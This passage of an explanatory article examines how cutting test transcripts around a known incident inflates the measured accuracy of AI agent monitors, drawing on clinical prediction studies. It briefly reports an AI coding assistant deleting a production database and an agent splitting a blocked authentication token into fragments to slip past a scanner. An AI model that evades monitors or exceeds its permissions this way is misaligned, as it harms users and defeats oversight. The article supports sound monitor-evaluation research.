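# How outcome-anchored observation windows can inflate the measured performance of AI misbehavior detectors

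## What is an outcome-anchored observation window?

AI agents are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools, for example to run commands, edit files or query databases. They sometimes work unsupervised for hours, and occasionally one does something its user would never have approved. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) describes how an AI coding assistant wiped a startup's production database during a routine migration in July 2025.

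Developers use a second program, called a monitor or detector, to score an AI agent's work for signs of misbehavior such as deception, sabotage or a breach of policy. To test a monitor, researchers run it on recordings of past work, some of which contain misbehavior, and count its hits and false alarms. They have to choose which part of each recording to give the monitor, a choice that is easy to overlook. If they first find the misbehavior and then cut the excerpt to fit around it, the excerpt is an outcome-anchored observation window. Nobody can make that cut in live use, because the misbehavior has not happened yet and in most cases never will.

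### What a monitor reads and returns

A run is one recorded episode of an agent working. The transcript records the run as a sequence of steps, which are messages, tool calls or outputs. The incident is the step at which the misbehavior takes place. A run is positive if it contains an incident and benign otherwise. Locating the incident takes judgment. When four annotators with a security background marked the first rogue step in the *StepShield* runs, their agreement was 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

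Monitors differ in what they read. *Monitoring Monitorability* lists the prompt, the agent's actions, its final output, its internal neural activations and its chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they act, as possible inputs. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that reading this reasoning can work far better than reading actions and outputs alone. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the monitor in its coding agent, Claude Code, sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, so that the agent cannot persuade it to make a bad decision.

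A monitor returns either a verdict or a score. The Claude Code monitor first gives a yes-or-no verdict on each action it checks, then reasons at length only about the actions it flagged. Other monitors return a suspicion score, which triggers an alarm if it exceeds a set threshold.

### From test runs to a score

Felicia and colleagues tested their monitors on 108 positive and 108 benign runs. The best monitor, a language model prompted to look for safety violations, flagged 103 of the positive runs, which is a recall (the share of positives caught) of 95.4%. It also flagged 6 of the benign runs, a false-positive rate of 5.6%. A monitor built from 847 text patterns had a recall of 86.1%, but it flagged 77.8% of the benign runs.

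Precision is the share of alarms that are correct. It depends on the base rate, the share of runs in real use that contain an incident, as well as the monitor. Half the runs in this test were positive, and about 94% of the language model's alarms were correct. Felicia and colleagues calculate that at a base rate of 8.1%, precision drops to 60% for the language model and 8.9% for the pattern-matcher. The base rate in ordinary use may well be lower. If one run in a thousand contained an incident, the language model's precision would be below 2% at the same recall and false-positive rate.

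A false-positive rate can count individual calls or whole runs. Anthropic reports a rate of 0.4% per call for the Claude Code monitor, measured on 10,000 real tool calls. The run-level false-positive rate is the share of benign runs with at least one false alarm, and it can't be calculated from the per-call rate alone. If false alarms were independent, a benign run with 40 calls would have a 15% chance of at least one, but they probably cluster in a few runs, which would lower the share. The monitor also missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a later, larger test in which it blocked 89% of 1,053 planted dangerous commands.

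All these figures change with the threshold. A common measure that doesn't depend on a single threshold is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative. *Incorporating repeated measurements into prediction models in the critical care setting* (Plate, van de Leur and colleagues, 2019) describes it the same way, with diseased patients as the positives and healthy patients as the negatives. Random scoring gives an expected AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

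*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how much the AUROC depends on which runs are compared. An agent attempts two programming tasks ten times each, failing the easy task once and the hard task nine times. A predictor that uses no information from the runs assigns a risk of 0.1 to every attempt at the easy task and 0.9 to every attempt at the hard task. When each of the ten failures is paired with each of the ten successes, the failure has the higher score in 81 of the 100 pairs, the scores tie in 18, and the success has the higher score in one. Counting ties as half, the AUROC is 0.90, but within either task it is 0.5. The scores reflect only which task is harder, which doesn't help anyone decide whether to stop an attempt in progress.

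### The window and its reference point

Choosing the observation window, the stretch of each run that goes into the comparison, requires the same care. Its position needs a reference point, such as the start of the run or the incident.

Suppose a coding agent works for 40 steps and deletes a database at step 31. An evaluator who wants ten-step excerpts cuts this run to steps 22 to 31, so the deletion is the last thing the monitor reads. The test set also includes a benign 40-step run. That run has no incident to mark where an excerpt should end, so the evaluator might use its last ten steps or the whole run. The monitor gives the database excerpt a high score and the benign run a low score, and the evaluator records a success.

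Nobody following the database run at step 22 could have known that a window had just started. A live monitor that read the latest ten steps at every step would score steps 22 to 31 at step 31, but by then it would already have scored 21 earlier excerpts of the same run, with nothing to indicate which excerpt mattered. A 40-step run contains 31 ten-step excerpts, and the anchored test scores only one of them.

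| Window in the 40-step run | Steps | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| First ten steps | 1–10 | Run-time |
| Latest ten steps, read afresh at every step | 1–10, 2–11, and so on to 31–40 | Run-time |
| Ten steps ending with the deletion | 22–31 | Outcome-anchored |
| Ten steps ending five steps before the deletion | 17–26 | Outcome-anchored |
| Last ten steps of the run | 31–40 | Outcome-anchored |

A run-time window is one whose position a program can compute during the run. Plate and colleagues call a single fixed stretch, such as a patient's first 24 hours in intensive care, a static window, and a series of stretches a dynamic window. *Continue or Restart?* (2026), a study of coding agents, uses a "decision landmark", which is a fixed amount of transcript text. At that point, the monitor scores every run still in progress on the part completed so far.

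Moving an anchored window earlier does not make it a run-time window, because placing it still requires knowing when the incident occurred. The lag is the number of steps from the end of the window to the incident. For an incident at step 31, a window covering steps 17 to 26 has a lag of five. Using the last ten steps of a run poses a milder version of the same problem, since those steps can be identified only when the run is over.

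### Three tasks that one score may describe

Is there anything wrong, then, with showing the monitor steps 22 to 31? That depends on the task the score is supposed to describe.

One task is judging finished runs, as when an auditor goes through yesterday's transcripts to find which ones contain an incident. The monitor may read all 40 steps, including whatever followed the deletion, such as error messages, a hurried attempt to restore a backup, or an apology. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests this ability by giving monitors a request together with the completed response. Its test set pairs each of 1,505 misbehaving responses with a benign response to the same request. Cutting every run to its last ten steps is fair for this task, because an auditor can do the same. Cutting the database run at step 31 is harder to defend even for this task, because the auditor does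 not know that step 31 matters, and finding that out is a good part of the work.

Catching the incident as it happens is a stricter task. The monitor may use steps 1 to 30 and the deletion command that the agent proposes at step 31, but not the command's result or steps 32 to 40. Felicia and colleagues explicitly require the monitor to see one step at a time, never look ahead, and judge each action before it takes effect. The Claude Code monitor works under the same limits, as does one that OpenAI built for agents that run for hours or days. OpenAI's monitor follows the whole run so far and can pause the session. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an incident that shows why a monitor may need to consider earlier steps. After a scanner blocked an agent from using an authentication token, the agent split the token into two fragments and put them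 back together at run time, and each step could look acceptable on its own.

Warning before the incident is stricter still, because the window has to close before step 31. Much of the research on AI agents here concerns ordinary failure rather than misbehavior, but the problem has the same form. In *EarlyEval* (2026), a predictor follows a run and, at any step before the end, can either predict the result and halt the run or let it continue. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues confine their predictors to opening stretches of a run that are "online-computable". This excludes a window such as the first half of the run, because at step 20 of a 40-step run nobody knows yet how long the run will last.

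A single alarm can count as a success in one task and an error in another. If the monitor flags the database run only at step 25, the auditor would count that as a hit, though a lucky one. The alarm is also a good warning, provided that benign runs set it off less often. It gets no credit as a catch under the *StepShield* rules, because the agent had done nothing wrong by step 25. The pattern-matching monitor fired on average five steps before the first rogue step. Because it also flagged many benign runs, Felicia and colleagues attribute the early alarms to harmless code that happened to match its patterns, which seems right.

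A score on steps 22 to 31 measures only whether the monitor can tell that excerpt from a benign one once somebody has found the incident. Anyone who plans to deploy the monitor needs to know whether it would perform as well on runs whose outcome is not yet known. A monitor that responds to little besides the deletion command could perform almost as well on those runs. But if the evaluator used different rules to cut the positive and benign runs, the excerpts may differ in ways unrelated to misbehavior. Those differences can raise the monitor's score in the test even if they never occur in deployment.

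### Names for the fault

Clinical researchers encountered this problem earlier, in patient records rather than transcripts. Yuan, Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal bias in case-control design*, named it temporal bias. They object that a doctor has to assess every patient in real time, without knowing who will later fall ill. Sherman, Gurm and colleagues (2018), in *Leveraging Clinical Time-Series Data for Prediction*, distinguish event-dependent indexing, which counts back from the death or the abnormal test result, from indexing on a moment that does not depend on the outcome, such as hospital admission. They consider event-dependent indexing a form of data leakage and found that it produced misleadingly good scores. They would allow it for training a model but not for testing one.

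*The Framing of machine learning risk prediction models* (Lauritsen, Thiesson and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "right alignment" for an arrangement very close to the database example. Records of patients who develop the condition stop some time before its onset, and records of the other patients stop at the end of the hospital stay.

AI research has no settled term for this practice. "Outcome-anchored observation window" describes how an evaluator cut the test data and does not imply that the resulting score is too high, too low or about right.

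## How can anchoring raise a score when the detector is no better?

An evaluator can raise the AUROC without changing the monitor by choosing positive windows that are easier to recognize or benign windows that are easier to dismiss. Outcome anchoring can do either. In the simplest case, the signs of misbehavior only need to grow stronger as the incident approaches.

### A signal that grows toward the incident

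Suppose a monitor's scores on benign windows follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Its scores on positive windows also have variance 1, but their mean is m(k), where k is the lag in steps. If an evaluator draws one positive and one benign window at random, the difference between their scores is normal with mean m(k) and variance 2, because the variances of independent scores add up. The AUROC is the probability that this difference is greater than zero:

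AUROC at lag k = Φ(m(k)/√2)

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than x, so the AUROC is 0.5 when m(k) is 0.

The table below uses invented values for m(k), from 2 at the incident down to 0.25 fifteen steps earlier. The last column gives recall at a threshold that 5% of benign windows exceed.

| Lag k | m(k) | AUROC | Recall at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.92 | 64% |
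| 5 | 1 | 0.76 | 26% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.64 | 13% |
| 15 | 0.25 | 0.57 | 8% |
| Average | | 0.72 | 28% |

Suppose two tests use the same monitor and the same benign windows. Ending every positive window at the incident gives an AUROC of 0.92. Spreading the positive windows evenly over the four lags gives 0.72, which is exactly the average of the AUROCs at the four lags, because AUROC is the share of positive-benign pairs that the monitor ranks correctly.

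The 0.92 fairly measures how well the monitor ranks the incident step against a random benign step, but not how well it gives early warning. The 0.72 depends on which lags are averaged. Adding windows at lag 20, with m(k) halved once more, would lower it to about 0.69.

Yuan and colleagues argue that patients who will later fall ill start out much like everyone else and become increasingly different until the disease appears, which would explain why the signal grows. A study that looks only at the period just before the disease appears can miss earlier signs. One of their examples is Lyme disease, which begins with a tick bite, followed by a ring-shaped rash and then arthritis. The researchers who first described it in 1976 studied only patients who already had arthritis, and they recognized the rash as a warning sign but not the bite.

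AI agents show a similar pattern in at least one setting. *Last Step Matters* (2026) tracked agents' confidence during long tasks. Compared with its average over the first 70% of a run, confidence at the final step was 15 percentage points higher in runs that ended correctly and 6 points lower in runs that ended incorrectly. The difference between the two groups therefore shifted by 21 points. These were ordinary failures, though, and deliberate misbehavior could show a different pattern. An agent might discuss a plan for sabotage at step 5 and carry it out at step 31 with a command that looks routine, in which case m(k) would peak long before the incident.

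### Excerpts that give away the label

The calculation above assumes that benign windows differ from positive ones only in the signal. Anchoring often breaks this assumption too, because a benign run has no incident to mark where to cut it.

Take the coding agent that deletes a database at step 31 of a 40-step run. An evaluator who wants to test early warning ends the positive excerpt at step 26 and uses the last ten steps of a benign run for comparison. The two excerpts might end like this:

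| | Positive excerpt | Benign excerpt |
|---|---|---|
| Second-to-last step | The agent counts the rows in the orders table | The agent runs the tests, and all 14 pass |
| Last step | The agent opens the migration script | The agent reports that the migration is complete |

Neither excerpt contains anything suspicious. But if all the excerpts follow this pattern, a rule that flags every excerpt without a closing report gets an AUROC of 1.0. The rule is useless in live use, where almost every window ends mid-task.

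The length of an excerpt can reveal the label in the same way. If the evaluator keeps positive runs up to the incident and benign runs in full, the positive excerpts tend to be shorter. *MGP-AttTCN*, a paper on a model that predicts sepsis, describes this problem in hospital records. Half the patients who developed sepsis did so within 3.4 hours of admission, while patients who did not develop it usually had longer records that ended with normal test results. Both the length and the final values made the groups easy to distinguish, so the researchers cut each comparison record to the length of a sepsis record.

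In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) measured how recording length affects the scores of robot monitors. All 262 failed attempts ran to the limit of 220 steps, whereas successful attempts stopped as soon as the robot finished the task. A score that only counted recorded steps reached an AUROC of 1.000 on all 18 validation splits and all three held-out sets. One of the real monitors, which tracks how long it has been since the robot's arm last made progress, had an AUROC of 0.979 on complete attempts but only 0.637 when the researchers restricted it to an early stretch of each task. The researchers had not anchored any window to an incident, but the length of the complete recordings still leaked the outcome. At step 60, a live monitor has 60 steps of data whether the attempt will succeed or fail, so it can't use the final length.

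### Reading the aftermath

Now suppose the evaluator places the deletion in the middle of the excerpt, so that the monitor reads steps 27 to 36. At step 32, a query fails because the database no longer exists. At step 33, the agent writes, "I have made a serious mistake." At step 35, the user asks what happened to the orders. A monitor could flag this excerpt because of the apology or the complaint, even if it would have let the deletion command through.

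An auditor may use such clues, but a test that includes them cannot show whether a monitor would have stopped the command. It also favors monitors that do well on incidents somebody noticed. If the agent had quietly copied the database to an outside server, there might have been no error message or apology to find.

An experiment on checking physics solutions suggests how much a clue about the outcome can help. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) asked eight language models to find errors in 237 step-by-step solutions, first without the correct final answer and then with it. Seeing the answer raised mean balanced accuracy (the average of the share of flawed solutions flagged and the share of sound solutions passed) from 0.637 to 0.796. Nearly all the improvement in finding errors came from solutions with a wrong final answer, where recall rose by 0.299.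 On the 24 solutions that reached the right answer despite an error in the reasoning, recall changed by −0.083, with a confidence interval that included zero.

A rule that compared only final answers and ignored the reasoning would have had a balanced accuracy of 0.888. Yeadon and colleagues also told seven of the models that a solution's own wrong answer was the correct one. The models then flagged a share of flawed solutions 66 percentage points lower than when they were given the true answer, although the solutions were the same. The study did not vary the observation window, so this result is an analogy for the effect an apology might have, rather than a measurement of it. Still, it shows that a monitor's score can improve greatly without the monitor getting better at the task the score is supposed to measure.

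### Reading benign runs at a quiet moment

A benign run can contain steps that look alarming. Suppose an agent deletes a temporary table at step 18 and resets a test database at step 19, both at the user's request, then finishes at step 40 with a summary of its work. A cautious monitor might flag steps 18 and 19. If the evaluator scores only the last ten steps, those false alarms never appear in the results.

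In the normal model, a quiet closing summary lowers the mean score of benign windows, say from 0 to −1. Positive windows at lag 5 still have a mean of 1, so the difference between the means is 2 and the AUROC rises from 0.76 to 0.92. This is the same increase the evaluator would get by moving the positive windows right up to the incident, even though the monitor is no better at recognizing what comes before an incident.

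The same thing can happen in hospital data, because patients about to go home are usually stable. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the most likely reason some of its sepsis models scored higher when the comparison records ran until discharge. A review, *Early Prediction of Sepsis in the ICU Using Machine Learning*, describes how one research group saw performance drop drastically after it stopped comparing patients at the onset of sepsis with other patients at discharge. The group concluded that its earlier task had been "too easy".

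### How many chances each run gets

A test that takes one window from each run also hides how often a monitor would raise a false alarm over a complete run. Let p be the probability of a false alarm at each step of a benign run. If the steps are independent, the probability that all n steps pass without an alarm is (1 − p)^n, so the run-level false-positive rate is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a monitor has a probability p of 1% of raising a false alarm at each step, independently of other steps, it would flag 9.6% of ten-step benign runs, 39.5% of 50-step runs and 86.6% of 200-step runs. To limit false alarms to 5% of 50-step benign runs, the evaluator would have to lower p to about 0.1%.

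Real steps are rarely independent. If an agent is testing a company's defenses with permission, the same suspicious-looking file may come up again and again, and a monitor that flags it once will probably flag it again. Suppose 5% of benign runs are like this, with a 20% chance of a false alarm at each step, and the other 95% never cause one. The average rate per step is still 1%, but the share of runs flagged is very different:

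| Steps per run | Benign runs flagged, independent steps | Benign runs flagged, alarms concentrated in 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 4.5% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 5.0% |
| 200 | 86.6% | 5.0% |

If every step of a run gave the same result, the run-level rate would be 1%, however long the run. The formula therefore predicts the run-level rate poorly when alarms cluster, and an evaluator needs complete benign runs to measure how much they cluster.

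To detect agent runs that will end in a wrong answer, *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) sets a threshold without assuming independence. It takes the highest score from each successful run and sets the threshold from the distribution of these maxima, because a monitor raises an alarm at some point in a run exactly when the run's highest score exceeds the threshold. By the paper's formula, keeping the run-level false-alarm rate at or below 1% with 95% confidence requires at least 299 successful runs.

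In a separate part of their physics experiment, Yeadon and colleagues showed the models each solution one step at a time and counted it as flagged if any step triggered an alarm. They warn that false positives accumulate with length under this rule. But the two models at the extremes didn't flag more sound solutions this way than when they read each solution whole. DeepSeek's model flagged about 82% step by step and 92% whole, while Anthropic's Fable 5 flagged about 3% and 4%. The instructions also differed between the two conditions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having more chances to raise an alarm.

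The number of steps considered in each run also affects the AUROC. Suppose every run has 50 independent steps. The incident step has a mean score of 2, and every other step, in positive and benign runs alike, has a mean of 0. Comparing the incident step with one random benign step gives an AUROC of 0.92. Comparing the highest score in each complete positive run with the highest in each complete benign run gives 0.66, because an ordinary step in the benign run often scores higher than the incident.

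### When the bias vanishes or reverses

If m(k) is the same at every lag, moving the positive window doesn't change the score, provided that the cut itself doesn't reveal the label. This might happen if an agent has a hidden instruction from the start and a monitor of its internal activations detects the instruction equally well at every step. Yuan and colleagues point out that fixed features such as a patient's genes are largely immune to temporal bias for the same reason. But a monitor that relies only on such a signal can't tell whether an incident is 30 steps away or about to happen.

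The amount of inflation also depends on how the signal reaches its final level. Yuan and colleagues re-examined a reported association between heart attacks and a blood protein, which the original researchers had measured in patients only at the time of the attack. They simulated protein levels over the period before the attack and sampled patients at random points in it. If the level had risen steadily, the association would have been only 17% to 52% as large as reported. If it had jumped within the first 1% of the period, the association would have been at least 98% as large. After such an early jump, the level stays constant for nearly the whole period, so the time of measurement makes little difference.

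Bias from the choice of window also disappears when the evaluator cuts positive and benign runs by the same rule and the rule uses only information available to a live monitor. Taking the first ten steps of every run meets this condition. Using the same rule is not enough on its own. In the robot data, the researchers used complete attempts for both successes and failures, and the length still revealed the outcome. The first-half windows that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues rule out have the same problem.

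Many researchers try to make anchored windows comparable by onset matching, giving each benign run a pretend incident time drawn from the incident times of positive runs. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) does this for cardiac arrest in hospital. The model reads each arrest patient's clinical notes up to six hours before the arrest. Every other patient gets a pretend arrest time within their stay, and the model reads their notes up to six hours before that. *Stable Prediction of Adverse Events in Medical Time-Series Data* (2025) instead samples prediction times so that the time since admission has a similar distribution in both groups. This keeps a model from learning that patients with longer records tend to be healthier. In AI research, *Telling FIBS* (2026) filters and controls for length in a dataset of AI responses with and without deliberate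 falsehoods.

Matching can remove clues from length and position, but it doesn't change how close the positive windows are to the incident. In the first table, the benign scores have the same distribution everywhere, so giving benign runs pretend incident times would leave the anchored AUROC at 0.92. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction* describes its procedure as preventing temporal bias. That claim is too strong because, although the procedure makes the two groups comparable, each real window still ends six hours before an arrest whose timing nobody could have known then.

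Anchoring can also lower a score. If the evaluator scores each positive 50-step run only at the incident but each benign run by its highest step, the positive run gets one chance at a high score and the benign run gets 50. The same monitor's AUROC drops from 0.92, when each run contributed a single step, to 0.41, which is worse than guessing. Do and colleagues explain that long hospital stays produce higher maximum scores by chance alone, and they measured this reversal in sepsis models. In the robot data, the failed attempts were longer, so extra chances would tend to raise the AUROC instead.

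A score can also fall simply because the window leaves out the best evidence. For the agent that discusses its sabotage at step 5, a ten-step window ending at the command omits that discussion. A monitor that reads the complete run up to the command would have a better chance of detecting the sabotage.

### Training on anchored windows

Anchoring the test windows makes a monitor's score inaccurate, while anchoring the training windows changes the monitor itself and may make it worse. Either problem can occur without the other. A badly trained monitor can get an accurate low score when tested on run-time windows, and a well-trained one can get an inflated score on an anchored test.

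To isolate the effect of training, Sherman and colleagues compared models on test data that mimicked real hospital use. For predicting death in hospital, a model trained on windows counted forward from admission had an AUROC of 0.882, while one trained on windows counted back from the end of the stay had 0.831. For predicting low potassium, the figures were 0.829 and 0.740.

A model trained only on data from close to the event may never learn what the earlier stages look like. Yuan and colleagues trained models to predict childbirth from insurance claims made three months before delivery, when the mothers were well into pregnancy. They then gave the models claims from January and had them predict which women would give birth during the year. The January claims contained little useful information about women who gave birth between October and December, since most were not yet pregnant or only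 just pregnant. The models should have been unsure about these women, but they confidently predicted no birth. A monitor trained only on the last few steps before an incident could make the same mistake, giving early steps low scores because they don't resemble the final ones.

A prompted language model may need no training on such excerpts, but someone still has to choose its alarm threshold. Suppose benign closing summaries have a mean score of −1 and other benign steps have a mean of 0, both with variance 1. A threshold that 1% of the summaries exceed would produce false alarms on about 9% of the other steps.

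## What did medicine find when it scored the same models both ways?

Researchers can use hospital records to measure how much an outcome-anchored test inflates a model's score. Because every measurement is time-stamped, they can score the same trained model twice, on windows counted back from the outcome and on windows that a bedside program could have located. The anchored score was usually higher, in one case by more than 0.15 AUROC, but it was sometimes the same or lower. Some studies also changed other things along with the window, so they are weaker evidence of the window's effect.

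### Counting back from death or discharge

Sherman and colleagues used 49,909 adult admissions from a Boston intensive care database, of which 5,244 ended in death. They summarized the 12 hours before each prediction in 1,222 numbers, such as the patient's lowest and highest glucose readings, and trained a linear classifier on them. In the anchored version, the classifier made one prediction per patient, 24 hours before the patient died or went home. In the other version, it made one prediction 12 hours after admission.

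The mortality model had an AUROC of 0.963 when it was trained and tested on anchored windows. It did significantly worse when tested on windows counted from admission. The anchored test compared dying patients with others who were nearly ready to go home, which made the two groups easy to tell apart.

The 0.831 that an anchored mortality model scored under realistic conditions appears to belong to a different model, so subtracting it probably wouldn't measure the inflation. The reason to think so is that its unanchored counterpart, which scored 0.882, made repeated predictions throughout each stay. In the repeated version, the anchored windows ran backward from the end of the stay in 24-hour steps until they reached admission. Anchoring did not inflate the score in this version, as the anchored model scored slightly lower on anchored test windows than on admission-based ones, and the difference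 was not statistically significant.

This makes sense, because anchoring distorts a score by selecting part of the record, and steps counted backward through a whole stay cover nearly the same hours as steps counted forward. Sherman and colleagues suspect that the single-prediction score was high because the model made its one prediction close to the end of the stay, when the cases are easiest.

Training a model at a single moment can also hurt its performance when that moment has nothing to do with the outcome. When Sherman and colleagues trained a mortality model only at hour 12 and then ran it throughout the stay, it scored 0.821, about the same as the anchored model.

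Their other task was to predict whether a patient's potassium would be low 12 hours later. A model trained and tested on anchored windows, which ended 12 hours before each blood test, scored 0.897. When tested on predictions made every 12 hours from admission, the same model scored 0.740, and a model trained on that schedule scored 0.829.

The drop of 0.157 comes from one model in two evaluations, but the evaluations differ in more than timing. Many of the 12-hourly points had no blood test to check the prediction against, so the researchers carried the patient's last result forward. The anchored model also had an AUROC of 0.897 when predicting from 12 hours before each blood test, while a model trained and tested at the moment of each test reached only 0.738 on almost the same set of tests, even though predicting closer to the result should have been easier. Sherman and colleagues don't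 explain this gap, so the direction of the potassium result is more trustworthy than its size.

### The same mortality model at six distances from the end

Pardo, Gómez and colleagues (2026) made a more detailed measurement in *Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework*. Their neural network uses 48 hours of routine measurements, such as blood pressure and coma score, to estimate a patient's risk of dying in intensive care. They adapted it to four databases, using the last 48 hours of each stay. Then, without retraining it, they tested it on earlier windows, ending as much as 72 hours before death or, for survivors, before discharge.

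| Hours before death or discharge | Boston | Amsterdam | Many US hospitals | Bern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.965 | 0.974 | 0.955 | 0.986 |
| 6 | 0.938 | 0.944 | 0.920 | 0.910 |
| 12 | 0.907 | 0.921 | 0.898 | 0.852 |
| 24 | 0.883 | 0.906 | 0.868 | 0.824 |
| 48 | 0.842 | 0.825 | 0.820 | 0.767 |
| 72 | 0.789 | 0.772 | 0.768 | 0.729 |

The AUROC falls as the lag increases in every column, as the lag formula predicts for a signal that grows toward the event. However, Pardo and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement near the end comes from the survivors, whose scores fell as they recovered. The average score of the patients who died was already high in the earliest windows and stayed roughly flat for one to two weeks. An evaluator who looked only at the AUROC would probably have credited the model with detecting that death was approaching.

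The patients differ somewhat between rows, since a window 72 hours before the end requires a longer stay. In Boston, the number of stays falls from 6,232 to 2,183. The network was also trained only on final windows, so Pardo and colleagues regard its scores at longer lags as a lower limit on what a model built for early warning could achieve.

They also checked what a doctor would have seen on their display, which gave almost no usable warning despite an AUROC above 0.95. The display combines the mortality model with a discharge model and puts each patient in one of four states, including "dead within 48 hours" and "dead later". Depending on the database, 54% to 85% of the patients who died never made a lasting move into the "within 48 hours" state. For the others, the median warning was one to four hours. Yet at a well-chosen threshold, the same mortality models identified 89% to 95% of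 deaths from the final window. Pardo and colleagues attribute the poor warning to the display's fixed thresholds rather than the ranking of patients, and better thresholds might help.

### One sepsis model, three evaluation strategies

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is one of the most common targets for prediction in intensive care. Do and colleagues took neural networks trained on Boston records to estimate, every hour, a patient's risk of developing sepsis in the next six hours. They tested them on other Boston patients and, without retraining, on 40,132 stays in Berlin, of which 4,134 involved sepsis. They scored the same predictions in three ways:

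- Fixed-horizon evaluation takes one score per patient, a set number of hours before the onset of sepsis. Six hours was the standard setting.
- Peak-score evaluation takes each patient's highest score at any hour before onset. It imitates an alarm that goes off once, when the score first crosses a threshold.
- Continuous evaluation takes every hourly score before onset. Hours within six hours of onset count as positive and all other hours as negative, with weights to compensate for differences in length of stay.

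Patients without sepsis have no onset. In the unmatched version, their records ran until discharge or the seventh day. In the matched version, each of them borrowed an onset time from a randomly chosen sepsis patient whose onset came early enough to fit within their own stay. Switching from unmatched to matched records changed the AUROC as follows:

| Evaluation | Boston | Berlin |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed horizon, six hours | −0.14 | Little change |
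| Peak score | +0.04 | +0.08 |
| Continuous, six hours | −0.06 | Little change |

The fixed-horizon score fell in Boston because matching moved the comparison patients' observation windows away from the hours before discharge, when their predicted risk dropped markedly. Their borrowed onset times usually fall earlier, when these patients look more like those who will develop sepsis. In Berlin, the unmatched score was not higher at the six-hour horizon, but it was at most others.

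Matching had the opposite effect on peak scores because a few calm hours before discharge cannot lower a patient's peak. Before matching, the patients without sepsis had longer records, which gave them more chances of a high score. Matching shortened those records and made the sepsis patients stand out more.

In another analysis, Do and colleagues took the peak only from the last hours before onset and excluded patients whose stays were too short. Matching then lowered the AUROC instead of raising it. They attribute this reversal to excluding the short stays. Using the same number of hours for every patient may also have contributed, because it removes the advantage of a long record but keeps the effect of an approaching discharge.

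A lower score after matching isn't necessarily more accurate. Do and colleagues prefer continuous evaluation without matching, because a hospital would run the model until patients left, including during their calm final hours. This method gave an AUROC of 0.84 in Boston and 0.67 in Berlin. The unmatched fixed-horizon score in Berlin was only 0.61, so there the anchored test made the model look worse. The two Berlin scores measure somewhat different things, though, since continuous evaluation also counts the early hours of sepsis patients as negatives.

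Shorter horizons generally raised the scores. In Boston, at one hour before onset, the fixed-horizon AUROC reached 0.92 and the continuous one 0.87. These scores don't measure how often the alarm would sound. At a threshold that caught 80% of sepsis, patients without sepsis in Berlin would have set off 0.55 alarms an hour, or about 13 a day. Silencing the alarm for four hours after each one would have cut this to about three a day.

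### Predicting births from pregnancy

Yuan and colleagues explain why an anchored model can fail in use even if it performs perfectly on its own test. Suppose a model can distinguish people who are six months from a heart attack from healthy people. It may still be unable to predict heart attacks six months ahead, because if the risk is equally high throughout the year before an attack, the model will also flag people who are 11 months away. Those are false alarms for a six-month prediction, and the anchored test contained no such people.

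Their childbirth experiment separates the effect on the test from the effect on training. It included 30,000 women who gave birth between February and December 2015 and 30,000 women of similar age and location who did not give birth that year. Each model received one month of a woman's insurance claims.

| Month of claims used for training | Month of claims used for testing | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
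| Three months before delivery | Three months before delivery | Highest |
| Three months before delivery | January | Lowest |
| January | January | In between |

In the anchored windows, women who did not give birth received a matched date in place of a delivery date. The upper two rows use the same models, and Yuan and colleagues describe the drop between them as a collapse. The lower two rows use the same test, so the difference between them is the performance lost to anchored training. Even the models trained on January claims scored lower than the anchored models did on the anchored test.

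When both were trained on anchored windows, a recurrent neural network also beat logistic regression, a much simpler method, on the anchored test but lost to it on the January test. A researcher who relied on the anchored test would have picked the wrong model. Yuan and colleagues chose childbirth as an extreme case because pregnancy changes a woman's medical records so abruptly, and few illnesses would produce such a clear result.

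They also had real measurements to compare with their simulation of the blood protein linked to heart attacks. Among 7,128 patients with more than one reading, readings from the same person typically varied by 12.2 mg/dl, and the average level was 49.4 mg/dl. Selecting the heart attack patients' lowest readings made the association 52% as strong as selecting readings at random, while selecting their highest made it 137% as strong. The choice of reading alone could therefore change the apparent strength of the association more than 2.5-fold.

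Two anchored studies can reach different results, as happened with research on olive oil and heart attacks. Researchers at a Spanish hospital asked heart attack patients and comparable people about their diet over the past year, and found that those who consumed the most olive oil had fewer heart attacks. An Italian study that covered two years found no benefit. Yuan and colleagues simulated both designs with data from a long-running survey of American nurses, using 3,188 women who had had a heart attack and 94,893 who had not. One-year windows showed the protective effect. With two-year windows the effect was weaker, and only 41% of the simulated studies found a statistically significant result.

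Yuan and colleagues call the protective effect an artifact of the method. The simulation does not establish that, because a real benefit that wore off within a year or so would also fade as the window grew. The simulation does suggest that the two studies could have reached different conclusions even if olive oil affected Spaniards and Italians identically.

### When the training data change as well

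Two other studies offer a less clean comparison, because they trained the anchored and unanchored models on different patients. In *Design matters in patient-level prediction*, Reps, Ryan and colleagues rebuilt two published models that predict dementia and type 2 diabetes from insurance claims. The original designs compared people at the date of their diagnosis, or some time before it, with people who had no diagnosis. Reps and colleagues also trained models to predict diagnoses in the three years after an ordinary medical visit, then tested all the models on visits from later years.

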